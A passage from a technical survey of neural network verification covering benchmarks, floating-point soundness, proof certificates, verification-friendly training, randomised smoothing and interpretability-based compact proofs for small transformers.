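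#### The state of the units

A ReLU network can become harder to verify without any change in what it computes. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's tool ReluSplitter does this by rewriting units that are always on or always off. Suppose a unit's weighted sum z always lies between 1 and 3. The unit is always on, so its output is z, which we can also write as

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

The rewritten network computes the same function, but each of the two new units can be on or off, so the verifier has more cases to check. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems in this benchmark, NeuralSAT solved 90% and PyRAT 78%. The time limit for the rewritten networks was three times that for the originals.

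The number of undecided units therefore predicts how much computation it takes to verify a ReLU network better than the total number of units does. Sigmoid units have no equivalent of the always-on ReLU unit, which a line represents with zero error. The closest case is a sigmoid unit whose input range is so narrow, or so far into the flat part of the curve, that two lines enclose the curve almost exactly over that range.

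#### Whether the specification is true, and by how much

Another benchmark tests the worst-case theory. Edoardo Manino built it by turning 100 random logic formulas, with up to 100 variables each, into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The construction is nearly the same as the one in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Half of the formulas have a solution, and tools get about 100 seconds per problem. Four tools solved all 100 problems in 2026, so NP-completeness is not an obstacle at this size. NNV and n2v found counterexamples for all 50 false specifications but proved none of the 50 true ones.

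A true specification is also harder to prove when it holds by only a small margin. The competition reports do not give margins, so it is hard to tell whether a tool failed on a large network because of the network's size or because the margin was small.

### The distance to language models

Language models are much larger networks, of a type called transformers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) has 405 billion weights, roughly 3,000 times as many as the classifier with 138 million weights, which is among the largest networks in the competition. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many as the classifier.

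Transformers alternate attention layers, which combine information from different words, with fully connected blocks. In Llama 3.1 405B, each of the 126 fully connected blocks takes 16,384 numbers, passes them through 53,248 hidden units and returns 16,384 numbers. Each block has about 2.6 billion weights.

The units in these blocks are closely related to the sigmoid. Llama uses z·σ(z), known as SiLU or Swish, and many other models use GELU, which has almost the same shape. SiLU is close to z for large positive z and close to 0 for large negative z, with a minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28. A verifier can calculate a sigmoid's output range from the two ends of its input range alone, but it cannot do this for SiLU, which falls and then rises. Llama also multiplies each SiLU output by a second weighted sum, so the verifier needs bounds for a product of two uncertain quantities, and attention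 layers contain more products of this kind.

Scaling up CROWN's 2018 time of 1.8 seconds for three layers of 1,024 units by its formula gives roughly 14 years for one set of bounds on an ordinary fully connected sigmoid network with 126 layers of 53,248 units, using the same hardware. A computer a thousand times as fast would take about five days, if it had enough memory. A large company could afford that, but the bounds would almost certainly be too loose to prove anything, and each further split would require more bounds.

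Small transformers already show this problem. The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and three attention heads (parallel attention units). The α,β-CROWN team deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and replaced a common normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. The networks classify only about 60% of test images correctly. The specification is that changing each pixel by up to 1/255 does not alter the classification. α,β-CROWN proved this for 123 of 200 images. ACT reported proofs for all 200, but the α,β-CROWN team had already removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, so the competition would be unlikely to expose a false proof.

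Researchers have also proved local robustness for transformers that classify text, with each proof covering one given sentence. In 2020 Zhouxing Shi and colleagues did this for sentiment classifiers with up to three layers, allowing small changes to the lists of numbers that represent one or two words. In 2021 Gregory Bonaert and colleagues extended this work to networks with up to 12 layers and to replacing words with synonyms.

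The competition's own text benchmark, safeNLP, covers two tasks: recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and recognising medical questions. An existing language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, which a small network with 128 hidden ReLU units then classifies. The verifier examines only this small network, not the language model. Each specification requires the network to give the same classification throughout a box of inputs that contains a sentence and its rephrasings.

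In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 specifications within 20 seconds each, proving 418 and refuting 662. A counterexample here is a list of 30 numbers inside the box, and there may be no sentence that the language model converts into those numbers. A proof also does not cover a new rephrasing that the language model places outside the box.

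## Can the verifier's own answer be trusted?

A "proved" verdict may not hold for the deployed network, for two reasons. The verifier may have bugs. Even if it has none, its proof usually assumes exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds after nearly every step.

### How rounding changes an answer

A 32-bit floating-point number (single precision) holds 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Just above 2^24 = 16,777,216, it can represent only even whole numbers. Suppose a unit adds four terms from left to right:

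16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 − 0.5

The exact sum is 0.5. In single precision, the first addition should give 16,777,217, but the computer rounds this to 16,777,216 and loses the 1. The result is −0.5, so a specification that requires a positive output holds in exact arithmetic but fails when the network runs in single precision. With 64-bit numbers, or with the 1 added last, the result is 0.5. Graphics cards split long sums across many processors, so the order of addition can differ between machines and even between runs.

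The two-unit network y = σ(2x) − σ(2x−1) has a similar problem when x is far from zero. Its exact output is positive for every real x. At x = 10 it is about 0.0000000035, but in single precision both sigmoids round to exactly 1 and the program returns 0. Between −1 and 1, rounding does no harm, because the total error is below a millionth and the margin is 0.072. This error bound assumes that the computer's exponential function is accurate to its last few binary digits.

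### False guarantees

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images that a verifier had wrongly declared safe. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, and concentrated on cases where the margin was almost zero. In 82 of 320 cases, they found an image inside the supposedly safe region that the running network classified differently. They ran the networks in five standard ways, on ordinary processors and graphics cards, and found failures in all five. CROWN, whose bounds are looser, could not prove robustness in any of these borderline cases, so it did not wrongly declare any of them safe. But they could still design a network for which CROWN gave a wrong answer.

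In 2021, Zombori and colleagues showed that whoever designs a network can also exploit rounding errors in the verifier's own solver. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that sound bound propagation avoids this weakness. But they show that even when a verifier handles its own rounding perfectly and correctly bounds the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, the running program's output can fall outside those bounds. They built digit classifiers whose behaviour depends on the computing environment. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. None of the eight verifiers they tested detected all of the planted behaviour.

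Ordinary networks are much less prone to false guarantees. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a formally proved certifier that calculates Lipschitz constants with exact fractions. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false guarantees only for changes of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to matter, and a search at the usual distances found none.

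The result was different when an adversary chose the weights. Murray increased the rounding errors about a millionfold without changing the Lipschitz constants, so the certifier could not detect the change. One such network still classified 98.33% of digits correctly, but at least 24 of its 9,549 guarantees at the usual distance were false. Rounding therefore matters most when the margin is tiny or when the supplier of the network has a reason to cheat.

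### Rounding outwards

A verifier can protect its calculations from rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Suppose it keeps only three decimals and calculates the two-unit network's output at x = −1. The two sigmoids are about 0.11920 and 0.04743, and their true difference is about 0.07178.

| Method | First sigmoid | Second sigmoid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
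| Round to nearest | 0.119 | 0.047 | 0.072 |
| Round outwards | 0.119 to 0.120 | 0.047 to 0.048 | 0.071 to 0.073 |

Rounding to nearest would support the false specification y > 0.0719. Rounding outwards leaves it undecided.

Outward rounding guarantees bounds that contain the exact output. Szász and colleagues prove that these bounds also contain the running program's output if the verifier uses the same precision and adds the terms in the same order. If the order is unknown, the verifier needs a limit on the error that holds for every order. Murray uses a standard limit, under which the error in a sum of n products is at most about n × 2^(−24) times the sum of the terms' absolute values. This limit is about 8 for the four-term sum above, so a verifier using it would not claim that the result is positive.

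Murray builds this into a robustness check. A rounded network has no useful Lipschitz constant, since two almost identical inputs can still get outputs that differ by a whole rounding step. The check therefore uses the exact network's constant L and subtracts two rounding errors, one at the tested input and one for the worst input within the distance ε:

computed margin − L·ε − (error at the input) − (largest error within ε) > 0

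For the two-unit network at x = 0, the computed output is 0.2311. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.46, subtracting Lε leaves about 0.0011. The two errors total less than 0.000002, so y > 0 still holds. In Murray's experiments, the stricter check lost few guarantees on every classifier except the one for CIFAR-10 images, and it took milliseconds per image.

Few developers claim this kind of protection for their tools. DeepZ and DeepPoly round outwards, but Szász and colleagues made both give wrong answers by changing the precision or the order of addition. GPUPoly, from the same toolbox, also allows for rounding in the network, but at single precision this allowance made it lose most of its guarantees on most of Murray's classifiers. PyRAT is the only entrant in the 2026 verification competition described as floating-point sound. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the claim had no stated restriction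 in 2025. The 2026 description limits it to ordinary processors, and PyRAT ran that year on a machine with a graphics card, so the claim may not cover all of its competition results.

### The exponential inside σ

Sigmoid networks have an extra difficulty because two software libraries can return slightly different values of σ(z) for the same z. The international standard for floating-point arithmetic fixes the result of every addition, multiplication and division to the last digit, but only recommends this for the exponential function. Some chips use a short table or a rough formula to save time. Murray's theory excludes sigmoid and tanh because computing them introduces further rounding.

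Even interval arithmetic, the simplest bounding step, can give wrong limits. It takes σ(l) and σ(u) as the limits of a unit's output because σ is increasing, but the computed σ may decrease in the last digit where the library switches from one formula to another. A verifier can allow for this by widening each limit by the library's largest possible error, but the proof then holds only for libraries and chips that stay within that error.

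Jia and Rinard suggest removing the problem by restricting weights and unit outputs to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large compared with any possible rounding error, the program can recover each exact sum by rounding the computed one to the nearest allowed value. A sigmoid would become a lookup table that gives the same outputs on every chip. The verifier would then have to analyse the table's step function instead of the smooth curve.

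### Wrong verdicts in the competition

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so one wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. A tool that guesses gains points on average only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. Ladner and colleagues list the penalties for the 2026 regular track, counting wrong answers together with missing or invalid counterexamples.

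| Tool | Penalties | Where most of them arose |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | invalid counterexamples across many benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | sentence classifiers (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | sentence classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | networks built from logic formulas (14) |
| ACT | 10 | sheared digits (7) |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators (2) |
| CORA | 1 | networks built from logic formulas (1) |
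| α,β-CROWN | 1 | planted counterexamples (1) |

The other five tools received no penalties. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Excluding Agate, the tools received 180 penalties against about 24,000 accepted answers, or about 0.7%.

This rate probably understates the errors, because a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Across 13 of the 16 regular benchmarks in 2025, the seven tools received 61 penalties, 55 of them for SobolBox, which reports specifications as true without proving them. On the sentence classifiers, SobolBox reported 795 of 1,080 specifications as true, while α,β-CROWN earned points for 647 counterexamples. The two tools therefore disagreed on at least 362 specifications, yet SobolBox received only 21 penalties there and still earned 6,950 points.

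Ladner and colleagues explain how, in earlier years, contradictory answers could both count as correct. The organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance, which in effect changed the question the tools were answering. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to meet the input conditions exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output met the conditions for a violation only to within 0.0001, the counterexample still earned 10 points, but only an exact violation could refute another tool's proof and make that tool lose points.

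Verifiers can therefore still contradict each other. On a 2026 cruise-control benchmark with 50 specifications, α,β-CROWN proved 34, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17, so at least one specification received both verdicts. None of the three tools lost points, probably because of the tolerance rule.

### Planted counterexamples

SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples, so organisers who use it know the right answer in advance and can catch a false proof without waiting for another tool to refute it. Zhou and colleagues found bugs this way in the established tools α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. They warn that attacks will improve, so someone will have to retrain the networks to keep the counterexamples hidden.

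The 2026 competition used 60 SoundnessBench specifications, of which at least 45 were false. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and received one penalty. NeuralSAT found 13 and received eight penalties. PyRAT found seven but received no penalties, so it usually gave no answer when it could not decide.

A clean run on such a benchmark does not prove that a verifier is correct. By the 3/n limit for clean tests, a verifier that gives no false proofs on 45 false specifications could still have an error rate of up to about 7% on similar problems. The benchmark's networks are also small, and a bug may appear only in larger ones.

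### Proofs that another program can check

To make a "proved" verdict as easy to check as a counterexample, the verifier has to output a certificate, which is a record of its reasoning that a small separate program (the checker) can follow. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* argues for certificates on the grounds that verifiers are too complex to prove correct, while a checker can be simple enough.

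For the two-unit network, a certificate can consist of the two lines from the one-pass proof. With z = 2x, these are

σ(z) ≥ 0.4726 + 0.2040z and σ(z − 1) ≤ 0.3893 + 0.1709z.

The checker confirms that each line lies on the correct side of its curve for z from −2 to 2. It then subtracts the second line from the first and confirms that the difference is positive at both ends of the interval. How the verifier found the lines does not matter. If the verifier had split the interval, the certificate would also list the pieces, and the checker would confirm that they leave no gap.

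Marabou, a verifier that splits on ReLU units, can produce a certificate in the form of a tree. According to *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024), each branching point records a split on one unit, and each leaf holds a list of multipliers that exposes a contradiction. The tree also records how Marabou tightened the bounds.

A one-unit network shows how the multipliers work. The function 2r − x, with r = ReLU(x), equals the absolute value of x. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and we want to prove that the output is below 1.5. A counterexample would need 2r − x ≥ 1.5. The verifier splits on the unit:

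- If the unit is on, r − x = 0. Adding −2 times this equation to the condition gives x ≥ 1.5, but x is at most 1.
- If the unit is off, r = 0. Adding −2 times this equation gives −x ≥ 1.5, but x is at least −1.

The certificate contains the split and the multiplier −2 for each case. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist for every contradictory set of linear conditions.

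### How large the certificates are

*Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports certificates for 113 of 180 problems from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The certificates had over 1.46 million branch ends in total, or about 13,000 each on average. Producing and checking them increased the running time only slightly. Marabou's own checker confirmed more than 99.99% of the branch ends, and a trusted general-purpose solver confirmed the rest.

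Harder problems need larger certificates. The number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of units, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing a full proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network. It proposes proving the specification for a simplified network and separately proving that the simplification is valid.

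In the original version, described in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts recording the proof, so the certificate would not reveal a mistake in the simplification. Marabou's built-in checker is an ordinary C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, so it can make rounding errors too. The Imandra checker avoids rounding errors by using exact arithmetic. Its developers used Imandra, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that the contradictions the checker accepts are genuine.

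Ladner and colleagues name making certificates compulsory as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until then, the organisers have to trust a tool's "proved" verdict unless another tool refutes it or they already know the answer.

### Certificates for sigmoid networks

Marabou's certificates cover only activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU. Two recent projects come closer to a checker for sigmoid networks, but neither provides a complete one. Murray proved the rounding theory in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Isabelle, with AI systems writing much of the proof. The theory excludes sigmoids, and the program that produces the guarantees is separate Python code without a formal proof. Bryant and colleagues proved in Isabelle that σ is increasing and derived formulas for its derivatives of every order. A checker could use these facts to justify a bounding line, but they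 did not build one for trained networks.

The missing step looks manageable. To check the line 0.4726 + 0.2040z, a program needs to compare it with σ only at the two ends of the range and at z ≈ −0.917, where the curve has the same slope as the line. The smallest gap is about 0.00004, so five or six correct decimals of σ are enough. A checker can compute these with exact fractions by adding the first few terms of the exponential series and bounding the remainder. It would have to do this for every curved unit in every piece of the input region, so a proof with 13,000 pieces and 100 such units would require checking up to 2.6 million lines.

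## Can a network be designed or understood so that proofs become cheaper?

The verifiers described so far take a finished network whose weights nobody chose with proofs in mind. Engineers can instead choose or train the weights to make a proof easy. They can also work out how a network computes its answers and use that knowledge to shorten the proof.

### Networks whose output can only rise

The guarantee that takes the least computation to prove comes from ruling out negative weights. Suppose all the weights of a sigmoid network are zero or positive, while the biases may have either sign. Raising an input then cannot lower any weighted sum in the first layer. Since σ is increasing, no unit's output in that layer can fall either, and the same holds in every later layer. Such a network is monotone, meaning its output never falls when an input rises. *Overestimation learning with guarantees*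 (2021) states this rule for every activation function that never decreases.

Over a box of inputs, the output is therefore lowest when every input is at its minimum and highest when every input is at its maximum. Running the network at these two corners gives the exact output range, however many inputs and layers the network has. Checking whether y > 0 throughout the box takes only one run, at the lowest corner, which either proves the specification or gives a counterexample.

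Changing the minus sign in the running example to a plus gives σ(2x) + σ(2x−1), which has only non-negative weights. Its outputs at x = −1 and x = 1, 0.167 and 1.612, are its exact minimum and maximum on the interval. The actual running example has an output weight of −1, and its output peaks inside the interval, so the values at the two ends do not bound it. A network with only non-negative weights cannot reproduce a curve that rises and then falls.

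*Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (2022) illustrates this loss of expressive power with the statement "exactly one of a and b is true". A monotone network cannot represent it, because the output has to rise from 0 to 1 when a becomes true, then fall back to 0 when b also becomes true. The proof that verification is NP-hard encodes logic formulas that contain "not", so monotone networks are easy to verify partly because they cannot express the hard cases. They are also less convenient as classifiers with one output per class, because local robustness then concerns the difference between two outputs, and the subtraction reintroduces a negative weight.

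Sigmoid networks with non-negative weights can, in principle, approximate any monotone function. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that four layers with non-negative weights are enough if the layers alternate between an activation function that flattens out on at least one side and its mirror image. The sigmoid's mirror image, −σ(−z) = σ(z) − 1, is the sigmoid with its output shifted, so an ordinary sigmoid network meets this condition. ReLU networks with non-negative weights, by contrast, can produce only convex functions. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) shows that even when a monotone network can approximate a function, it can need many more units than an unrestricted network.

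### Limiting how strongly each layer reacts

Another option is to allow weights of both signs but limit the network's Lipschitz constant. Let ‖W‖, the norm of a layer's weight table W, be the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen a change in its inputs, measured as ordinary straight-line distance. A layer of sigmoids shrinks every change to a quarter of its length or less. For a network with h hidden sigmoid layers and a linear output, a valid Lipschitz constant is therefore

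K = (1/4)^h · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₕ₊₁‖

In the running example, the norms are √8 ≈ 2.83 and √2 ≈ 1.41, so K = 1.

If the output of a two-class classifier is a distance m from the threshold, the label cannot change for any input within a distance of m/K, called the certified radius. With a threshold of 0.2, the two-unit classifier has m = 0.031 at x = 0, so its certified radius is also 0.031, but the label stays the same up to a distance of 0.221. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) extends the rule to several classes, with m as the gap between the two highest outputs. The certified radius is then m/(√2·K), because a change of length r in the list of outputs can change the difference between two of them by up to √2·r.

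K does not depend on the input, so each certificate takes only one run of the network, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*. A program could attach a certified radius to every answer it gives, whereas a verifier may need minutes for each new input.

K is often far too large. In the running example, the first layer turns x into the pair (2x, 2x), and the output layer subtracts one from the other. Without the sigmoids, the output would not depend on x, yet the product of the norms would be 4. The product is exact only if each layer turns the changes it lengthens most into the changes that the next layer lengthens most.

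*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this loss by using orthogonal weight tables, which preserve the length of every change. Ordinary training steps would break this property, so the method multiplies each table by a small rotation instead of adding a correction. After each pass through the training data, it replaces every table with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

Sigmoids work badly in this design. With orthogonal weights and ten sigmoid layers, K is at most (1/4)^10, or about one in a million, so the output would be almost constant. Multiplying the weights by 4 would compensate only where z is close to 0, because the sigmoid is flatter everywhere else. LipNeXt applies the absolute value to some units and leaves the others linear, so the slope is always 1 or −1.

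The drawback appears in the gap between ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which it provably gives the same class to every input within a given distance. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet of larger ones in 1,000 classes.

| LipNeXt network | Distance | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
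|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network and extra generated images | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, two billion weights | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, two billion weights, trained for distance 1 | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Unrestricted networks reach about 99% on CIFAR-10 and about 90% on ImageNet. The certified distances are also small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a total distance of 36/255 lets them all change at once by about two thirds of one brightness level out of 255. Restricted networks do improve with size, however. On a 400-class part of ImageNet, widening the layers from 1,024 to 4,096 units raised certified accuracy at distance 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

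Plain fully connected networks do much worse on photographs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports 89.1% ordinary accuracy on small pictures of clothing for a fully connected ReLU network trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, about the same as without that restriction. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, such a network reached only 57.7%, roughly 30 percentage points below the best Lipschitz-limited designs. The paper suggests that fully connected ReLU networks may lack the capacity to be both accurate and robust on CIFAR-10.

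### Training for the bound

Certified training keeps the architecture but minimises an upper bound on the worst error anywhere in a small box around each training example, rather than the error at the example itself. This bound is usually calculated with interval arithmetic. When it is low enough, the same calculation proves that the network is locally robust at that example.

In the running example, interval arithmetic gave y a lower bound of −0.612, too low to prove y > 0. If training moves the second unit's bias from −1 to −5, the lower bound becomes σ(−2) − σ(−3) = 0.072, and one pass of interval arithmetic proves y > 0. But the output at x = 1 rises from 0.150 to 0.833. If 0.150 was the right answer, the network has become easier to verify but much less accurate at that input.

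Training methods therefore aim for both accuracy and provable robustness, and differ mainly in how they combine the two. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares several. The oldest, interval bound propagation (IBP), takes a weighted average of the ordinary error and an interval bound on the worst-case error. MTL-IBP averages the interval bound with the error at the worst input that a gradient search finds. SABR also searches for a bad input, but calculates the interval bound only on a smaller box around it. That bound may not hold for the full box of allowed inputs, so a separate verifier has to prove robustness after training.

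Alessandro De Palma and colleagues published typical figures for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 in 2024. When every pixel could change by up to 2/255, ordinary accuracy was about 80% and certified accuracy about 63%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures were about 53% and 35%. Kaulen and colleagues tuned SABR better and raised both kinds of accuracy by more than a percentage point at 2/255. At 8/255, they found only marginal progress since the first interval methods, and IBP was still among the best choices for users who care more about ordinary accuracy.

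Published results are probably too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their methods on the same test images they use to report accuracy. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, every method's results were worse.

The proofs can still take a lot of computation. Verifying the MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at the smaller distance took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours without changing which settings performed best. Oddly, interval arithmetic gives the best results in training, although it is the loosest of the bounding methods. This is possibly because training can change the weights until the simple bounds become tight, while a verifier cannot change the weights of a finished network.

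### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing turns a network into a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, without changing the network's weights. The smoothed classifier runs the network on many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far its label is guaranteed to stay the same. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s in every input, and the most common label appears with probability p, where p is more than 1/2. The certified radius is at least

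s · Φ^(−1)(p)

where Φ^(−1)(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The proof works because moving the input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and a small shift can change the probability of any label only by a limited amount, whatever the network does.

The two-unit classifier labels inputs between −0.221 and 0.721 "high". At x = 0 with s = 0.25, a noisy copy of the input is therefore labelled "high" with probability 0.81. The certified radius is 0.219, very close to the distance at which the smoothed label changes.

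This guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so it does not protect anyone who runs the original network directly. In the spiked network, for example, the output at x = 0.3005, inside the spike, is −0.756 and the label is "low". Noisy copies of that input rarely land in the spike, and the network labels about 93% of them "high". Averaging over these copies removes the spike, so the smoothed classifier labels x = 0.3005 "high", with a certified radius of about 0.37.

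A computer normally has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) calls the guarantee probabilistic. Running more copies can make the chance of a wrong certificate very small. The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works for sigmoid networks of any size that classify noisy inputs well. Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 49% of ImageNet test images at a distance of 0.5, when no other certified method worked on ImageNet. But for an image with 150,528 numbers, a distance of 0.5 allows each number to change by only about a third of a brightness level.

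### Turning an explanation into a proof

These methods make proofs require less work by changing the network or how people use it. Understanding how an existing network works can also help. The one-line proof that y > 0 in the running example depends on knowing that both hidden units compute the same increasing curve and that the first is always further along it.

Trained weights rarely follow an explanation so neatly. Suppose training had left the second output weight at −1.01 instead of −1. The output is then

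y = [σ(2x) − σ(2x−1)] − 0.01·σ(2x−1)

The explanation covers the part in square brackets, and the last term is leftover noise. Because of that noise, knowing only that the bracket is positive is no longer enough. The bracket is still the same symmetrical bump, and its lowest value on the interval is 0.0717, at x = −1. The noise term is at most 0.0074, so two evaluations prove that y is at least 0.064.

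Mechanistic interpretability tries to find explanations like this for trained networks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether such explanations give shorter proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had a single attention layer and no fully connected layers. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible sequences.

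The models give each number an amount of attention that grows about 3.4-fold with every step up in the number's size, then copy whichever number receives the most. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use different parts of this explanation. Each strategy is a program that calculates, from the model's weights, a guaranteed lower limit on its accuracy over all sequences. They measure a proof's length by how much arithmetic the program does.

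| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the details of the attention pattern | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick based on the explanation | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It relies on a mathematical property of these transformers. If a model is right on all the related sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it is also right on the original sequence. Checking every list of 20 numbers would mean running about 10^36 sequences, but the computation needed for the shorter proof grows only with the square of the list's length.

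The proofs in the last two rows are about the same length. The trick adds two quantities that both depend on the same number. A crude proof takes the worst case of each separately, which introduces the same kind of error as interval arithmetic does with x in the running example. The explanation shows which quantities barely vary, and the trick uses this to avoid most of the error, which doubles the proved accuracy.

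### The noise that nobody can explain

Gross and colleagues name "compounding structureless errors" as the main obstacle. The attention pattern comes from multiplying four matrices. One simple component, which ranks the inputs by size, makes up almost all of the product and is about 620 times as strong as the next one. The rest looks random and has no useful function.

A proof cannot ignore it. If the program approximates each of the four tables separately and assumes that the errors combine as badly as possible, the bound on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proved accuracy is trivial. Multiplying the tables out would give the actual error, but a short proof is meant to avoid that computation. Bound propagation has the same problem with worst-case errors in deep networks.

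In the interview *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross said that activation functions seem to be the parts of a network that make proofs hardest to shorten. Without them, a program could multiply all the weight matrices together just once.

### A fully connected layer that adds up rectangles

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examine such a layer in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Their models add two numbers modulo 59, so the count returns to 0 after 58. Each model contains a fully connected layer of 512 ReLU units.

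Earlier researchers had found that the models represent numbers as waves, using cosines and sines of a few frequencies, and that the fully connected layer doubles these frequencies. They had confirmed this only by running the layer on every input. Yip and colleagues found out how the layer does it. A suitable integral over all angles φ gives exactly the doubled wave:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c))

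Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, k is the frequency, and the integral runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each hidden unit contributes one rectangle under the curve inside the integral, so the layer approximates the integral by adding up the areas of these rectangles.

This leads to a short proof. In the part of the calculation that matters, the slope of the curve is at most 2, so the width of each rectangle limits its error. Adding up these limits takes one step per unit and covers all pairs of inputs at once. The same argument turned 13 tests of the running example into a proof.

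For the four frequencies in the main model, the proved limits on the relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70. These limits are informative because they are below 1, but the actual errors were only 0.03 to 0.05. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors cancel. In 100 of the 151 models they trained, every unit used the same main frequency for its input and its output, as their explanation of the network requires.

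### Does a better explanation give a shorter proof?

The best test of this claim uses a task for which researchers had published competing explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs.

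They wrote two proof programs, one based on an earlier explanation and one on their own. Both use the method from the running example with the weight of −1.01. Each program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, calculates the gap between that network's correct answer and its next-best one, and then computes an upper bound on the difference between the idealised and real networks. If the gap is larger than this bound, the real network must also be right.

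Proofs based on the earlier explanation gave a lower bound of 0% on every network's accuracy. Proofs based on the new one gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every pair. In the new explanation, the task's symmetry makes the idealised network treat all pairs alike, so one run covers them all.

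Proofs based on the new explanation also established nothing for about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected these networks and found that many did not work as the explanation describes, so the failed proofs had exposed gaps in their understanding. Researchers had used an experiment on the network's internals to support the earlier explanation, but it did not reveal such a gap, since it gave similar results on a network for which that explanation could not be true.

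There is good evidence that a short and tight proof requires a good explanation, at least for behaviour over all inputs of small networks. The evidence that a good explanation leads to such a proof is weaker. Yip and colleagues had a detailed and apparently correct explanation, but their error bounds were still 10 to 16 times the actual errors. Wu and colleagues accept that a poor bound is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the proof program may have been too conservative. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the tightness and length of such proofs as measures of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, but a low score can also result from a poorly written proof.

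Gross told Filan that reasonably short proofs of a network's behaviour across a whole task cannot be found without understanding the network. Ordinary verifiers can prove local robustness for far larger networks without any explanation of how they work, but these proofs cover only tiny regions. Gross also counts only the time needed to check a proof, not the time spent finding the explanation. For the networks of Wu and colleagues, running all the input pairs took about two seconds, so the explanation saved no effort overall. It would save effort only on tasks with too many inputs to run.

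### Explanations that a computer finds

People wrote all of these proof programs by hand for one task at a time. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to produce them automatically. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe what happens in every layer of a model with a single list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The proof starts from this description and follows its error from layer to layer:

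error after a layer ≤ K · (error before it) + (new error in this layer)

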